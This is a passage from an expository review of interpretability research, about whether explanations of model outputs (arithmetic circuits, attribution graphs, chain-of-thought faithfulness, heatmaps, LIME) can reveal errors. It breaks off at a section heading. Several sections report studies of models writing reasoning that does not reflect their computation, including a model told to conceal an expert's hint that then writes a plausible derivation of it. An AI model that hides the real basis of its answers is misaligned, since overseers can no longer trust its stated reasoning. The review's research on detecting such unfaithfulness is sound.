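*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account of how this could happen. When Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. One neuron in these MLPs is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because many of them raise it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

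Their circuit had an average faithfulness score of 0.96 over the four basic operations, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough for a high score. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved most of those problems because other heuristics also supported the right answer.

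In simplified form, the score of a possible answer *r* is

score(r) = Σ a<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n,r</sub>

where a<sub>n</sub> is the activity of neuron *n* on this prompt and w<sub>n,r</sub> is the fixed amount by which each unit of activity raises the score of *r*. Suppose neuron A supports answers in the 150s, B supports answers that end in 8, and C supports answers in the 160s, all with weights of 1. Two wordings of 226 − 68 might then produce these results:

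| Wording | A | B | C | Score of 158 | Score of 168 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 158, right |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 168, wrong |

The same three neurons are active in both rows, and each does the same job. Only the balance between them has changed.

To see why the real model fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong matched more heuristics, although the researchers had suspected they might match too few. A list of the relevant neurons would therefore have been longer for the errors. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on these problems, but the measurement left out how strongly the neurons supported the wrong answer the model gave.

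*Failure by Interference*, the study of nested brackets, attributes errors to less reliable components that outweigh the reliable ones. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head favoured the right number of closing brackets almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, so those models already had the components needed to get the right answer. One neuron's average activity was −1.04 when the text needed one closing bracket and 1.29 when it needed four, and this change of sign reversed which answers it supported.

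Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a larger test of the same idea in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. But many of the most important neurons in the later layers were the same in all three formats.

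When a model solved a calculation in one format and failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying that of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit.

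This is much better evidence than one pair of decimals, but it doesn't show where the errors begin. The later neurons help write the answer, so their activity in a successful run already contains information about the right answer. The errors may begin earlier, for example in the heads that bring the numbers to the last token, which the experiment did not change. The transfer does show that right and wrong answers can pass through the same later neurons.

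### Accepting a wrong sum

In these examples, the activity of the shared components differs between right and wrong answers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe errors in which even the activity of important components looks the same. They asked four small language models whether worked solutions were valid. Each solution contained a sum, such as 5 + 8 = 13, and a conclusion, such as "Jane has 13 apples".

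| Sum | Conclusion | Do the two results agree? | Typical verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 apples | yes | valid | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | no | invalid | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | no | invalid | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | yes | valid | no |

The models did fairly well when the error appeared in only one place. Even the weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart correctly in about 60% of pairs. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, its score fell to 12.4%, and it usually failed by accepting the wrong solution.

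Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to what they call consistency heads, which compare the digits of the two results. In one such head in Qwen's layer 12, attention between matching digits was high whether both results were 13 or both were 16. In a solution with 16 in both places, they replaced the activity of six of these heads with their activity on a solution where only the sum was wrong. This let Qwen detect many more of the errors.

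An accurate explanation of the verdict is the same in the first and last rows: the two results agree. The wolf classifier's attributions were likewise the same for the wolf and the husky.

All four models completed the sums correctly every time. But the correct result is easy to read from Qwen's activations only in the higher layers, after the middle layers have compared the digits. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 to those of layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on pairs with the repeated error rose by around 81 points. A probe on the higher layers could therefore reveal that the solution is wrong, even though this information plays little part in Qwen's verdict. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar gap when models compare numbers in different notations. Probes could often identify the larger number from the models' activations, but the models'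 answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

Errors about facts can follow the same pattern. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use the association to answer correctly that he studied there, and wrongly that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention to the subject's name. A large change meant the answer relied on something the model had learned about the subject. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were of this kind.

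The errors that relied on an association depended on the same stages of processing as right answers. Methods for detecting false answers had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, but 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. Some of the similarity to right answers is guaranteed, because the sorting selected errors that depend heavily on attention to the name. But disrupting the activations at the name and at the last token, a test the sorting didn't use, also had similar effects on these errors and on right answers. So some errors look different from right answers inside the model, while others come from ordinary recall applied to the wrong question.

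### Choosing a level of description

Whether an explanation changes with the answer depends on what it describes. A trained model's weights are fixed, so an explanation consisting only of weights is the same for every answer. A full list of activations differs between almost any two prompts, even two the model answers correctly. We can't learn anything about errors just from the weights staying the same or the activations differing.

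A circuit lies between these extremes, and whether it changes can depend on the cut-off for including a component. In the invented subtraction example, a circuit of all neurons with an activity above 0.9 contains A, B and C for both the right and the wrong answer. With a cut-off of 1.4, it contains A and B for the right answer, but B and C for the wrong one. Someone could therefore use the same activities to report either that the explanation stayed the same or that it changed.

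The same ambiguity appears in real measurements. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) examined a small sample of 33 errors in which a language model wrote "is" where it should have expressed only possibility. Of the 2,302 features specific to expressing possibility, only 43.5% were active in these errors, and the active ones had 67.8% of their usual strength. The study describes this as a circuit that was too weakly active. But a list of active features would omit more than half of the 2,302, so it would look like a different circuit.

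Explanations can also be compared by the role each component plays, since the same neurons do not always do the same thing. Naganna and colleagues labeled each shared neuron by the kind of pattern it responds to, such as a range of results. On average, only 30.6% of neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably.

The choice of explanation should depend on the question. An explanation of how Llama subtracts needs to cover the components and their roles, and it can remain true when an answer is wrong. An explanation of why Llama answered 168 instead of 158 also needs to include how strongly each component acted on that prompt. A list of components omits these strengths, as the wolf classifier's attributions omitted its threshold, so it can be accurate but useless for finding an error. Descriptions that include the components'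 activity may do better, and classifiers can detect some reasoning errors from the structure of attribution graphs.

A difference between the explanations for a right and a wrong answer means little until it is compared with the differences among explanations for right answers. If the explanations for two correct subtractions differ as much as those for a correct and an incorrect one, the explanation has changed with the numbers in the problem, not with the error.

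### How distinctive a circuit is

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons, though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Subramani studied five models of up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the right answer. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or single neurons inside the MLPs. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

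They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they disabled circuits and calculated

gap = accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by disabling another task's circuit

A gap near zero means the circuit matters no more to its own task than the other tasks' circuits do. The table gives the median consistency and average gap for EAP-IG and RelP, a related method that also estimates effects by working backwards from the output.

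| Units | Method | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are similar across examples, but also across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

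These results make Sandoval's 100% overlap much less surprising. If circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their components, the circuits for two versions of the same question should also overlap heavily, whether or not the answers are right. The finding would be informative only if the circuits for right and wrong answers overlapped more than those for unrelated tasks.

Neuron circuits are specific to a task, but two examples of the task share few neurons, so a right and a wrong answer would probably have different circuits even if the error didn't cause the difference. We would expect this in arithmetic if the model uses a bag of heuristics, because different numbers match different patterns. Nikankin and colleagues found a stable set of neurons by averaging effects over many problems, which hides that variation. Sparse autoencoder features don't clearly solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B,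 the one model on which Li and Subramani tried them, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

A comparison of right and wrong answers has to keep both the unit and the method of finding circuits fixed, because changing the method can alter the circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

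## Traces of right and wrong reasoning steps

An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features of a model influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Unlike a list of components, it includes how strongly each part of the model acted on that prompt. If a model computes some of its errors differently from its right answers, these graphs are a good place to look for the difference.

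The largest test so far looked for errors in chains of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, usually as a series of steps. To work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), a model might write 5 + 9 = 14, then 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147. Each step the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the 14 in the next step.

A model's written reasoning is an output, like its answer, although people often call it a reasoning trace. The computation behind each token consists of activations, which the text may describe well, badly or not at all. An attribution graph is a trace of that computation. The text and the graph can differ, for example when a model writes a flawless derivation of an answer it took from a hint.

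### A graph for every step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). The method uses an attribution graph to predict whether a reasoning step is right. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three kinds of problems: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", single-digit arithmetic, and school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

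They first replaced each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but where an autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, a transcoder learns to produce what the MLP would have produced from that input:

f = the 128 largest entries of ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>x + b<sub>e</sub>)

MLP(x) ≈ W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>

Each transcoder has 131,072 features, but no more than 128 are active at once, so information has to pass through a few features that researchers can follow individually.

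For each written step, the researchers traced influence backwards from the most likely next tokens, through the active features, to the tokens of the input. They kept the parts of the graph that carried most of the influence, about 80%, and summarised the graph in three groups of numbers:

- Global statistics: the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output, which is high when the model is uncertain.
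- Node statistics: how active and influential the features are, and how they are spread over the layers.
- Topology: how densely the nodes are connected, which ones act as hubs, and how long the paths are.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned from these numbers alone to tell wrong steps from right ones. A simple logistic regression did about as well.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled every step as right or wrong. For the two artificial tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only steps where an automatic check agreed with the label. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a correct calculation with a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. On about 700 artificial steps, the larger model's labels matched people's 84.1% of the time, but after correction for chance the agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most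 disagreements concerned steps that followed an earlier error, which was another reason to discard those steps.

### Scores and false alarms

AUROC is another name for the AUC used with the chest X-rays. Here it is the chance that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a right one. Zhao and colleagues report it as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50.

The table compares the graph method with the best of ten other methods. The last two columns give the share of right steps that each method flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of wrong steps.

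| Problems | Wrong steps | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best other | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09% | 63.33% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17% | 88.42% |
| School mathematics | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61% | 86.34% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic. But errors are so rare that even a high AUROC leaves many false alarms. Of 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong and 988 are right. At this threshold the classifier catches about 11 of the wrong steps and also flags

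0.3709 × 988 ≈ 366

right ones, so only about 3% of its flags are justified. In school mathematics, where errors are more common, the figure is about 8%. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

The comparison also somewhat favours the graph classifier, which learned from labelled steps of the same kind. Most of the other methods need no training, and the best ones by AUROC use only the model's output probabilities or raw scores. Two probes were trained on labels, using the model's average activations over the step, but they scored only 53 to 56. For two of the three tasks, their best layer was the word embeddings, before the model had computed anything, so they evidently made poor use of what the activations contain.

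### What the classifier may be detecting

The global statistics include the output's probability and entropy, so the classifier might only be detecting when the model is unsure. Zhao and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by removing one group of the classifier's inputs at a time.

| Numbers used | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
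| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topology | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Without the output's probability and entropy, the AUROC on arithmetic is still 13 points above the best other method's, so most of that result doesn't depend on them. The researchers report no such test for the other two tasks, where the AUROC was already much lower. The graph may also still contain some information about uncertainty. Tracing starts from the most likely next tokens, using enough to reach a total probability of 95%, up to ten, so the graph has more starting points when the probability is spread over more tokens.

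Zhao and colleagues found that the activity and influence of the features mattered most and the shape of the graph mattered least, although they describe "structural fingerprints" of error. This finding fits the evidence that right and wrong answers can come from the same components acting at different strengths.

The timing of the graph raises another doubt. In the main experiments, the researchers computed it at the last token of the step, when the model had written the step and was generating what came next. When they computed it at the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC fell to 85.95 for arithmetic and 68.66 for Boolean expressions, but barely changed for school mathematics, at 70.32. A graph computed before the step cannot capture a mistake made during it. It may reflect a bad plan, or only the difficulty of the next step.

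A classifier could do well just by recognising hard steps. The arithmetic advantage persisted when Zhao and colleagues scored expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, so expression length doesn't explain it. But steps within one expression also differ in difficulty, so comparing right and wrong attempts at the same calculation would be a better test.

Transfer between tasks was poor, as the table of AUROCs shows.

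| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| School mathematics | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Two of the scores are below 50, which means the classifier tended to give right steps a higher probability of error than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different computational patterns. The results would look similar if the classifier had learned which operations are hard in each task. Either way, these graphs have not revealed a general sign of error. When the researchers plotted the graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay inside the region occupied by right ones, while some right steps lay in a separate region. The classifier may therefore be better at recognising right steps than wrong ones, which would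 explain the false alarms.

Finally, the graphs describe the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The original Llama wrote the steps, and the substitute might not have made the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution method only approximates the flow of information and that the transcoders offer only one possible set of features. One of the node statistics measures how much influence does not pass through any learned feature. Text with a mistake is unusual, so if the transcoders fit the model less well on unusual text, the classifier could be detecting the poor fit.

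The method can still find errors, but a classifier's score doesn't explain them. A developer would learn that a step is suspicious, but not what went wrong.

### Two corrected steps

Zhao and colleagues examined two examples more closely. In one, the model was given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the second step, mainly because a feature in a late layer was unusually active. The researchers traced this to a feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero just before the error, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the right answer, 147.

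In the other example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reduced the bracket to 41 and then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. The classifier's most important statistics suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model write −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

These explain individual errors, because they name a cause and correctly predict what happens when it changes. But there are only two cases, which Zhao and colleagues call a proof of concept. Suppressing multiplication would probably stop the model from multiplying where it should, so we would need to know how often the same change fixes other flagged steps and how often it breaks correct ones. A feature in the last layer is also close to the output, so its activity explains why the model wrote a multiplication sign but not why the feature became active too early.

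The corrections also don't confirm what the classifier learned from the other steps. The classifier uses summaries such as averages and counts, which don't include what any feature means. The researchers interpreted the features themselves when they looked at the graphs.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Even if a reader finds the error in the written text, the answer may not depend on the step that contains it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that the language model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, introduced an error into one written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted how often the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

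| Problems | Gemma's usual accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operators in the school problems and used misleading sentences in the others, so they also swapped the two kinds of edit. Misleading sentences in school mathematics led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, but changed numbers in the hard set's arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of edit. Gemma mostly reached the right answer on easy problems regardless of the text, but relied on the text for hard ones.

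Jia and Mu treat whether the text reflects the model's internal computation as a separate question, which their test cannot answer. When Gemma ignored a planted error, it may have detected the error without mentioning it, or it may never have used that step. In school mathematics, the main judge classified 94.5% of continuations as having no explicit correction. But the boundary between silently ignoring an error and correcting it depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions.

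Copying can also look like reasoning in tests of this kind. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model answered 150 common-sense questions using a supplied chain of thought. With a sound chain, its accuracy was 0.82. When the chain ended with a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer 76% of the time and its accuracy fell to 0.10. When the supporting step just before the stated answer was corrupted instead, accuracy was 0.83. Some of the misleading sentences that Jia and Mu inserted also state a wrong answer, so copying may account for part of their result. Copying is less likely to explain the results for the changed numbers.

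Even text that describes checking may have little influence on the model's answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 written checking steps in 314 responses. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, and 90.1% of them moved that answer's probability by less than 0.001. The paper argues that real checks would have led to at least one revision. This is suggestive, but a real check of a right answer would also leave it unchanged. Wrong answers that a proper check should have caught would be better evidence.

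### Unfaithfulness, uncertainty and wrong answers

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, the November 2026 study, found little sign that wrong answers have less faithful chains of thought, as they should if unfaithful text were a reliable sign of trouble. The study measures how far each step depends on parts of the text that it doesn't appear to use. Liu and colleagues first had another language model find the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies each step. They then compared the original model's predictions for the words of that step when it was given all the earlier steps, only the justifying ones, or none.

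D₁ = difference between predictions with all earlier steps and with only the justifying steps

D₂ = difference between predictions with only the justifying steps and with none

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In one example, the model Qwen3-30B had to find the area of a circle from its equation. It rearranged the equation, completed the square, read off a radius of 5 and gave the area as 25π. The step that finds the radius needs only the completed square. For that step, D₁ was 3.77 and D₂ was 25.0, so its unfaithfulness was 3.77 / (3.77 + 25.0), or 0.131.

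The researchers then added a private note in which an expert gave the answer as 25π, and told the model not to mention it. Qwen wrote another valid derivation with the same four stages, and the same steps supported each other. But unfaithfulness rose from almost zero to 0.125 at the answer, and from 0.047 to 0.172 for the whole chain. The answer was right both times, and a reader would see nothing wrong with the text. The effect was smaller on average across MATH, a collection of competition problems, where such notes raised unfaithfulness at the answer from 0.031 to 0.050.

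Unfaithfulness at the answer rose with uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the answer. The rank correlation was moderate to strong, ranging from 0.330 to 0.796 across all models and question sets. Unfaithfulness over the whole chain had no clear relation to uncertainty, and with Qwen3-30B the correlations were between 0.044 and 0.145. At intermediate steps, the relation between a step's unfaithfulness and its own uncertainty weakened with distance from the answer and sometimes reversed.

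The relation with wrong answers was much less consistent. Liu and colleagues report it as Cliff's delta, the chance that a wrong answer has a higher value than a right one, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means no difference, and delta equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when the AUROC is written as a fraction. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B on MATH, on a harder set of mathematics problems (Omni-MATH-2) and on questions that combine facts from several documents (2WikiMultiHopQA).

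| Measure | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness at the answer | −0.124 | −0.121 | 0.253 |
| Unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 0.188 | 0.147 | −0.181 |
| D₂ at the answer | 0.525 | 0.254 | 0.417 |

The values in the first two rows are positive on some sets and negative on others. On MATH, wrong answers were slightly less unfaithful than right ones. The value of −0.124 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.44, a little worse than guessing.

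The exception is D₂, the answer's dependence on the steps that justify it. In Qwen3-30B, it was higher for wrong answers on all three sets, and on MATH it would detect them with an AUROC of about 0.76. The relation was weaker in the other models, and almost absent in some. Difficulty may explain the relation. If a model can guess the answer from the question alone, the steps add little, and the answer is also more likely to be right. This would fit Jia and Mu's finding that Gemma relies on its written steps mainly when problems are hard.

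### Position in right and wrong arguments

In the other November 2026 study, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) split chains of thought into steps at words such as "Therefore" and "However". A language model labelled the relation between each pair of steps, for example as an inference or a repetition. The result is also a graph, but it shows how the written argument is organised and contains no information about the activations of the model that wrote it.

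A second network received the graph without the words and predicted whether the final answer was right. On graduate-level science questions answered by a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 65.9% for a prediction from the argument's length alone. For two other models, the figures were 65.4% against 57.6% and 64.8% against 61.4%. The organisation of the argument therefore provides some information about correctness that its length does not, though not much.

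Banfi and colleagues then used GNNExplainer to find which steps mattered most to the predictor, and a regression to see which properties those steps shared. A step's relative position in the text accounted for 54.9% of the feature importance in correct chains and 22.8% in incorrect ones. In correct chains, the important steps were concentrated in the first fifth to quarter, where the model mostly set out the problem and planned. In incorrect chains, importance shifted towards steps in the middle that combine many earlier ones.

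This explanation differs sharply between right and wrong answers, but as Banfi and colleagues point out, it explains the predictor, not the language model. Their comparison of early and middle steps uses chains that the predictor classified correctly, so it contrasts the predictor's evidence for "right" with its evidence for "wrong". We would expect those to differ, as heatmaps for "wolf" and "husky" do. A wrong chain that the predictor misclassified as right might well show the same emphasis on early planning as a right one.

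The percentages are also weak evidence of how useful position is for detecting errors. Removing position from the predictor's input lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, to 68.3%, which is within the variation between data splits. Removing each step's number of connections lowered it by 4.1 points. Adding a numerical summary of each step's content lowered accuracy to 64.8%, perhaps because the predictor had only a few hundred chains to learn from.

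The graph was almost useless for finding the faulty step. A version trained to classify individual steps recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of those with an error such as a miscalculation or an unsupported claim. A step can follow from the right earlier steps and still contain bad arithmetic. But the predictor was useful for choosing between whole chains. On another set of questions, picking the one it rated highest of five attempts gave 54.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 43.2%.

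### Comparing steps with right solutions

Researchers can locate wrong steps from the text without explaining the model. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model solve each problem 20 times and score each step by how well it matches steps in the solutions that reached the right answer. Two good solutions may add the costs of pencils and notebooks in a different order, but both need the two costs, so both should score well. A simple version of the method compares the meaning of steps, and a second version learns which parts of their dependency graphs the solutions share.

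With Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, the simple version had an AUROC of 0.710 and the graph version 0.691. The attribution graphs of Zhao and colleagues, which look inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.702 for the same model and collection. This shows no obvious advantage from looking inside the model, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different steps. Across three models and three collections, the graph version's AUROC ranged from 0.581 to 0.808, and it was the best method in seven of the nine combinations.

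The scores would be the same if a person had written the steps. Like the invented heatmap that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, they can warn of an error but don't show how the model made it. They also depend on a supply of right solutions. When Liu, Chen and colleagues used the majority answer instead of the known right one on questions that combine several facts, the AUROC stayed at 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama. The solutions chosen by majority overlapped with the right ones by about 80% for Phi-4 and only 28% for Llama. If a model usually makes the same mistake, the mistaken step matches the majority and gets a high score.

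The warnings can still help a model correct its mistakes. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers either told it only that the answer was wrong or also showed it the score of every step. Showing the scores improved the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5%, with the largest gains for the two models trained to reason at length.

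## What people conclude from explanations of wrong answers

People can catch a model's error from an explanation only if explanations of wrong answers differ from those of right ones and people notice the difference. When people miss errors, either condition may have failed. A better explanation method might fix the first problem, while a better display might be enough to fix the second.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One is meant to show the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other that it is a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Only the word "flute" reveals the error, so if the wrong label were another breed of dog, a reader might well accept it. Rudin also objects to showing heatmaps only for the correct label. Readers will take such a map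 as a reason for the label, even if the maps for all the other labels are identical and the model is always wrong.

This is a single photograph, and the maps may look alike partly because of how they are displayed. The network presumably gave "husky" a much higher score than "flute". If the software scales each map to its own largest value, the two maps can look the same even when their underlying values are very different.

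### Explaining bad sales forecasts

Researchers can search explanations for signs of a model's error without asking people to read them. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) did this in *Why Does My Model Fail?* for a model that predicted the monthly sales of a Dutch retailer's stores from 45 features. They used LIME, a method from Ribeiro and his co-authors that fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input. They listed the five most important features for every forecast in the test set, then compared the lists for large errors with those for reasonable forecasts.

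Features appeared in LIME's explanations at almost the same frequencies for large errors and reasonable forecasts. Advertising costs, for example, had a frequency of 18.8% for large errors and 18.7% for reasonable forecasts. This similarity doesn't make LIME unfaithful. The comparison covers only how often each feature appears, so the weights could still differ.

Lucic and colleagues then built a method that explains the error instead of the forecast. It takes LIME's top five features for a bad forecast, replaces their values one at a time with random values from the normal range, and runs the model again. It then calculates a reasonable range for each feature from the versions that no longer produce a large error. In one example, all five features were above their ranges. The store had 9,628 contract hours, for instance, while the range was 4,140 to 6,565.

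All five features were out of range for 48% of large errors and 24% of reasonable forecasts, so these explanations do contain a sign of error. It is a weak one, because only about 4% of forecasts had large errors. Among 1,000 forecasts, all five features would be out of range for

0.48 × 40 ≈ 19 large errors and 0.24 × 960 ≈ 230 reasonable forecasts

The method can't give advance warning, because calculating which versions have a small error requires the actual sales.

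People could read the ranges. The 44 of 75 participants who saw these explanations answered questions such as whether a given forecast would be badly wrong, and got 81.1% right. The other 31 saw no explanations and weren't asked these questions, so there is no baseline for that figure. Participants who saw the explanations were more likely to agree that they understood why the model made large errors, but they did not trust the model significantly more or less than the others did.

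### Birds without names

In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, people judged the models mainly by the predicted labels. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the label names so that participants had to use the explanations instead of comparing a name with the picture. They also used photographs of 200 bird species, which few non-experts could identify. They ran 19 studies with 50 people in each.

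They tested GradCAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. BagNet makes a heatmap of the evidence for each label and predicts the label whose map has the largest total. ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with prototypes, small patches of training photographs that it has learned to treat as typical of a species. ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct label, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds.

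| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | True label found, model right | True label found, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Kim and colleagues also ran GradCAM and BagNet on ImageNet photographs. Across all these studies, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and they were about 40% accurate on the distinction task.

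Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. The result therefore shows that people tended to believe the model, but not that the explanations caused this. The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. It was about 20 points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet, but only 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree.

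The numbers in the last column are low partly because a model that is wrong has found more evidence for a wrong label than for the true one. If its heatmaps are faithful, the map for the wrong label should look stronger, and anyone who picks the strongest map will miss the true label. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which label the model had predicted. When the GradCAM model was wrong, participants identified its prediction 53.6% of the time and the true label only 26.4% of the time. Their partial success at identifying the model's prediction probably led some of them to repeat its mistake.

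Participants often missed information that BagNet's maps contained. BagNet always chooses the label whose map has the largest total value, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to identify its choice. They did this 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, whereas a program that added up the values in each map would have identified the choice every time.

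For the two prototype methods, the study doesn't show whether the explanations lacked signs of an error or people missed them. Kim and colleagues simplified both methods after pilot studies. They left out ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights, and presented only the last two decisions in ProtoTree as open questions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding these values and sorting the prototypes by class is the opposite of how many such models work. The simplified versions may have left out useful information, though the full versions might have overwhelmed people.

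Newer prototype methods have not solved the problem. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) put their own method through a similar agreement test, with 60 people for each image collection. On bird images, participants accepted 61.1% of right predictions and 70.6% of wrong ones. The paper lists 80.7% and 57.3% for a rival method.

People still wanted explanations despite poor results. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

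### Heatmaps that ignore the face

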